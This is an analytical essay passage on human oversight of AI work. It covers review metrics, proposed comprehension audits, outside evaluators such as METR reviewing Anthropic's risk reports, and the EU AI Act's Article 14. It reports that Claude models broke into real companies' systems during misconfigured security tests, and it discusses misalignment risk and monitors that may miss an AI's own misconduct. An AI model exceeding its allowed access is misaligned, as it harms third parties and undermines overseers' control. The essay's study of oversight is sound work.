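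The trial was easier than real supervision in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and so could tell whether their way of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removed a central difficulty, knowing when a method is reliable enough to use. Participants don't seem to have learned much from the feedback, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves.

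Researchers have since applied the design to software. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts describe a program in ordinary language and an AI system builds it. The aim is to bring their results close to those of expert supervision. The paper avoids judging the finished code directly, because that takes expertise and coding faults can hide whether the system understood the request. For the checkout page, engineers who have never worked on payments could supervise the agent, and payment specialists could grade the outcome.

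*A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) lists two other uses: training a large model on a smaller model's imperfect labels, and replacing human labels with model-written evaluations. Both are cheaper to run, but neither directly tests a person's judgement.

All such experiments need a grader more reliable than the model. Such graders are becoming harder to find in fields where models now match or exceed specialists, although a formal proof or a physical measurement can sometimes replace the expert. Success on tasks that experts can still grade is also only indirect evidence about tasks they can't.

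### Records from everyday work

Experiments show what reviewers can do, while records from live use show how they perform under a real workload, such as a queue of forty changes. Most of these records are easy to collect, but people can game all of them.

| Measure | What it might show | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on review | Whether anyone had time to look | Leave a change open on the screen |
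| Share of changes the team reverts | How many faults got past review | Repair faults with new changes, or split work into many small changes |
| Time until someone discovers a fault | How long faults stay hidden | Stop looking for old faults, so that only quick discoveries count |
| Faults in reviewed and unreviewed work | Whether review makes a difference | Call a glance a review, or record faults as minor |

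Chan and colleagues suggest measuring time with software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen. They note that the software can't measure mental effort, and staff may object to the surveillance. Very short reviews are still informative, because nobody can read six changed files in twenty seconds. Long reviews are harder to interpret because part of the time may go into repairs, as in *Looks Fine to Me*.

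Revert counts, like the Claude Code team's, leave out unnoticed faults. Time to discovery is misleading for recent changes, because people have had only a month to find faults in last month's changes, so those faults will always seem to surface quickly. A team should compare changes at the same age, for example by counting the faults people discover within eight weeks of each merge.

The most informative of these measures, which Chan and colleagues call an oversight effectiveness retrospective, also takes the most work. A company randomly samples AI-generated outputs, such as code changes or analyses of experiments. For each one, it records what kind of human review took place, how much AI systems helped with the review, which defects people found, when they found them and how serious the defects were. A defect found during review counts as a success for oversight, and one found in production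 counts as a failure.

Comparing defects by level of review can mislead, because teams review risky work more closely. Suppose 5% of reviewed payment changes and 1% of unreviewed text changes later cause trouble. The payment changes cause more trouble because they are riskier, not because they were reviewed. To learn what review contributes, the team could choose some low-risk changes at random for full review and compare them with similar ones that skipped it.

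Chan and colleagues add that the processes that reveal defects may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones. If so, the records would make the AI's work, and the judgment of the people who approved it, look better than they were. Seeded errors can help here too, since a team can count how many of them its later checks would have caught.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

A reviewer may approve sound work for months without understanding it, and none of these records would show that until something unusual happened. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing understanding directly through comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research would explain it to auditors without AI help.

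The auditors choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model trains. It may consist of hundreds of code changes. They study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. Over about ninety minutes, they ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. At least one contributor must understand each important aspect of the work, but nobody has to understand all of it.

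The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. If a team fails, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the team's work until the team shows that it understands that work. Teams can appeal, and the result isn't supposed to affect anyone's performance review, since people who fear punishment would hide what they don't know.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases. In one, a team has built software that ranks trained models and promotes the best. The team leader says it excludes training runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see where the software does this, a colleague finds that it instead fills in the missing scores for those runs with the median, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether that has happened, and the team fails. In the other, an engineer reran a test after a strange result and never found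 the cause. The engineer's argument for ignoring the first result was weak, but they could explain what had happened and what remained unknown, so the team passes. The audit therefore measures whether people understand their work rather than whether the work is good.

Peh and colleagues use the same principle on a smaller scale. After candidates submit their work, they lose access to the AI and answer questions about what they submitted. An answer counts as right if it correctly describes the work, even if the work is wrong. Peh and colleagues cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code passed every test.

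Auditors can't examine everything, so they need to know how many audits would reveal a problem. The reasoning is the same as for hidden tests drawn at random. If a share f of contributions would fail, n independent audits all miss the problem with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability p, n must satisfy 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≥ p. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f), rounded up.

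For f = 25% and p = 99%, the formula gives 16.01, so the auditors need 17.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would thus expose a widespread loss of understanding, but a clean result gives only limited reassurance. If 16% of contributions would fail, there is still about a 5% chance that all 17 pass. The calculation also assumes that an audit never passes a team that should fail. If auditors detect only 80% of failures, they need 21 audits instead of 17. Failures may also cluster in one overworked team, in which case several audits of other teams add little information. When failure rates are low, Bodkin and colleagues recommend that auditors look for warning signs as well as choosing at random.

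Fewer human comments in code review may be a warning sign. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell from 3.96 to 1.82 for changes with no detectable AI use. For changes with detectable AI use, the figure was 1.44 by June 2026. The share of changes that another person reviewed held up better, at 79% without detectable AI use and 71% with it.

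Much of the fall in comments per line comes from larger changes. The study's monthly totals imply that the average reviewed change without detectable AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600. Comments per change fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10, while comments per line fell by about half. Changes with detectable AI use also received about 1.1 comments each, but averaged about 770 lines. Reviewers therefore seem to comment slightly less on each change, even though changes are much larger.

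Review was rarest for 42 accounts that submit changes in very large numbers, probably with automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But in repositories that were active throughout, people reviewed 44% in June 2026, so much of the decline comes from repositories that first appear in the data later.

Fewer comments don't prove that people pay less attention. Automatic reviewers may now catch the small problems that people used to mention, and the line counts include generated files. Much AI use also goes undetected because many tools leave no trace in the record. Bodkin and colleagues treat the figures as a reason to look more closely. The figures would be useless as a target, because a reviewer could meet it by commenting on spelling.

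Comprehension audits are still a proposal, and nobody has tested the grading rules on real teams. Bodkin and colleagues outline a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, and one criterion for success would be that they agree at least 90% of the time. But two auditors can agree and both be too lenient. If every team passed, the pilot couldn't show whether staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. The auditors could find out by including a few volunteers who had read only an AI-written summary of the work they claimed to have done.

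## Outside evaluators and legal duties

A company that plants errors or audits its own staff still chooses what to test and which results to publish. AI companies may also use their current model to help write the code that trains its successor, build and run the tests, and interpret the results. If the tests miss a fault in the successor, that model may still have the fault when it helps to build and test the next one.

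When a company uses a model to evaluate its successor, the evaluation can be wrong even if everyone acts in good faith, because the two models are likely to share errors. The company also has deadlines and a commercial reason to believe favorable results. An outside evaluator should have neither, and may ask for evidence that nobody inside the company thought to collect.

### Models that build their successors

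Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reports that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, on which "leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. More than 90% of the work involves at least collaboration with AI.

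Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can supervise and approve work in this sense without understanding it. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when a critic, Nathan Calvin, included the 26% figure in a list of complaints about Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was ordinary business. He may be right, but his reply leaves open who checks the work.

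The time available for checking may also be shrinking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks most of the acceleration is probably due to AI systems doing AI research.

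Models now also help assess their own risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such a review may find gaps in an argument, but it isn't independent of the models being assessed.

An episode from the same summer shows that preparing for an outside review can uncover mistakes before the review begins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and reported three in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

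Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about similar incidents, but a search that missed half of them would still have a 6% chance of finding all four, and its designers already knew what those four looked like. Because Claude was checking for misconduct by Claude, it might also overlook behaviour that it tends to consider normal.

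### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative.

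The sample size matters because a few negative answers, like a short run of passed audits, rule out very little. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

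The next review had a similar outcome. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August report's argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the misalignment it knew about would cause little harm. It thought it very unlikely that a model had severe misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere but had gone unnoticed. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from most of the remaining cases.

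The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

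METR's agreement about the models of July 2026 rests on those models' limitations, so it is weak evidence about their successors. A stronger model might not have the limitations that made its predecessor safe. A reliable way to detect misalignment, by contrast, could still work on a stronger model.

The reviewers also described their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could test its reasoning and compare it with the public version, but they couldn't search for incidents that Anthropic had left out or failed to notice.

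METR had much more access for its next assessment, in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. An outside opinion is particularly useful here because a company has an interest in finding that its models haven't crossed a threshold it set itself.

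### What evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team was getting access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

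In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What the company can do about publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review at Anthropic | The internal risk report | Veto or redact the review (it did neither) |
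| METR's November assessment at Anthropic | The internal risk report and extensive other private data | Redact private information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

A developer's right to redact can keep important evidence from readers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions existed and described them in general terms, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

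They still have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it has several plausible interpretations. Redactions don't always leave out so much. METR stated that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. Cotra works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An auditor's verdict is therefore a judgement call, and if the auditor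 publishes only the verdict, readers can't tell whether the audit was rigorous or went easy on the company.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that rules on independence would probably disqualify a financial auditor with comparable ties.

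METR's reviews count somewhat against the first of these charges, since METR has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The reviews can't show what a more distant evaluator would have added. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms for the embedded team, but the point about authority still applies under those terms. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Bank supervisors get their powers from the law, whereas METR gets its access through an agreement with the company it evaluates and can't stop a release, though it can embarrass Anthropic.

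Access doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reports. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models are becoming harder for people to oversee.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI systems used to select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide on welfare benefits. They don't include a coding agent that fixes a shop's checkout page or a model that helps its developer build the next model.

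Article 14 requires providers (the companies that develop these systems or have them developed) to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the organisation using it (the deployer) to carry out, or both.

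The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants might apply them like this:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it might mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Know which kinds of career the software ranks badly |
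| Remain aware of automation bias | Expect a ranking to influence their own opinion |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of success in the job |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Interview someone the software ranked last |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Halt the ranking if the results look wrong |

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for policing and border control, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second check is required because one person's approval may not be enough, although two people who both defer to the software can still make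 the same mistake.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27 moved the start date to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

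One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. On a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the legal scholar Johann Laux said that the Act requires people to mitigate risks, but companies still need standards that describe how. Laux also thought the International Organization for Standardization was far from finishing its standard on human oversight.

### Whether approval is enough

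Suppose the ranking software includes a second copy of its model, which reviews each ranking for unfair reasoning. The recruiter sees the top ten applicants, a note that the review found no concerns, and an "approve" button. Article 14 doesn't forbid this. It doesn't require a person to examine every output, and a machine check that removes some unfair rankings may well serve the article's aim.

The arrangement could still fall short if the recruiter can't see the applications or learn how the system ranked them. A recruiter who sees only the ranking and the machine review's reassurance has little chance of detecting an anomaly or knowing when to override the ranking. To understand the system's limits, the recruiter would probably also need to know the limits of the machine review, such as how often it misses an unfair ranking and whether it shares the ranking model's errors.

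The law is less clear if the recruiter has access to all this information but never opens it. Article 14 mainly regulates what the provider makes possible, so the provider may have complied. The deployer may not have complied with Article 26 if it allows only twenty seconds for each decision, because the support that article requires presumably includes enough time to do the job. No court has settled this, since the duties don't apply yet.

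The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published guidance that sets a standard the button would not meet. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) states that it offers no legal interpretation, so it can't settle what Article 14 means. It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and isn't just a formality, and effective if that involvement has a real, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm.

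The EDPS also considers a process in effect automated if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, even if a person makes the final decision. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool's predictions.

Where people rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS therefore proposes a presumption of automation, under which the deployer should treat the system as if it acted alone and arrange oversight accordingly. In the recruitment example, the employer would plan for the recruiter to approve nearly everything. It might have someone review a random sample of rejected applicants from scratch instead of counting on the recruiter to notice a bad ranking.

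The duty concerning automation bias may be the easiest to satisfy on paper. A provider could add a warning to the manual, and a deployer could mention the problem in training. But awareness may not change behaviour. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

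Laux describes a similar gap between instructions and results. An employer could hand an overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then tick a box to record that the overseer has been instructed. To find out whether the instructions work, someone would have to test what the overseer does afterwards. Laux would like researchers to test every such policy before anyone relies on it, but concedes that this is slow and expensive compared with using checklists.

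### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that rules of this kind can do harm. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. As a result, the policies legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the person in charge instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use. The agency and its supplier can also blame that person when something goes wrong.

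In support of part of this argument, Laux mentions research showing that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a person is overseeing it. If that person can't do the job, the trust is misplaced. Laux also cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, in which a person absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. For example, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, many people first blamed the pilots, although an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down.

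Green argues that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification before the agency adopts it.

Besides human oversight, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, meet accuracy standards and document how the system works. A reviewer's presence therefore doesn't excuse a bad product, which is a fair answer to the criticism that oversight replaces other safeguards. But for most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the law relies on providers to assess whether their own systems meet the requirements, which is also a form of self-evaluation.

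Another reply is that removing the overseer wouldn't repair the system, and would leave nobody to deal with cases its designers didn't foresee. The EDPS gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters missing or altered road markings. It argues that human judgement is essential there, but only if the person has enough time to react and controls that let them do so. This reply therefore works only for oversight that meets the conditions for effectiveness set out by Sterz and colleagues.

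In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux offers a third response, which is to accept that overseers are unreliable and design institutions around that fact. Democracies already do this with officials by limiting their terms, requiring them to justify their decisions and having several people decide together. Like Green, Laux moves responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. They differ mainly in emphasis, as Green wants proof before an agency adopts the system, while Laux concentrates on how to organise oversight on the expectation that it will sometimes fail.

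### Does accountability make people check more?

Holding reviewers responsible could make them more careful. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* (1996). In separate experiments, students and commercial pilots performed simulated flight tasks with automated aids that sometimes failed. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was working, and they made fewer of the errors that relying on it can cause.

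Bodkin and colleagues cite this experiment to support their expectation that comprehension audits would encourage staff to understand their work. But the experiment compared people who felt accountable with people who didn't, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. In another report on pilots in 1998, the researchers found that telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance, and that only those who said they felt accountable did better.

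In a later, more encouraging experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. So it seems to matter what people are accountable for. A developer has a reason to look for the double charge if they must explain why an approved change was safe, but has a reason to approve changes if they must explain why forty are still waiting.

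These experiments also gave participants other instruments to check the automation against. A recruiter who sees only a ranking and a note that a machine found no concerns has no such check, however accountable they feel. An employer that then blames the recruiter for an unfair rejection has created the crumple zone that Elish described.
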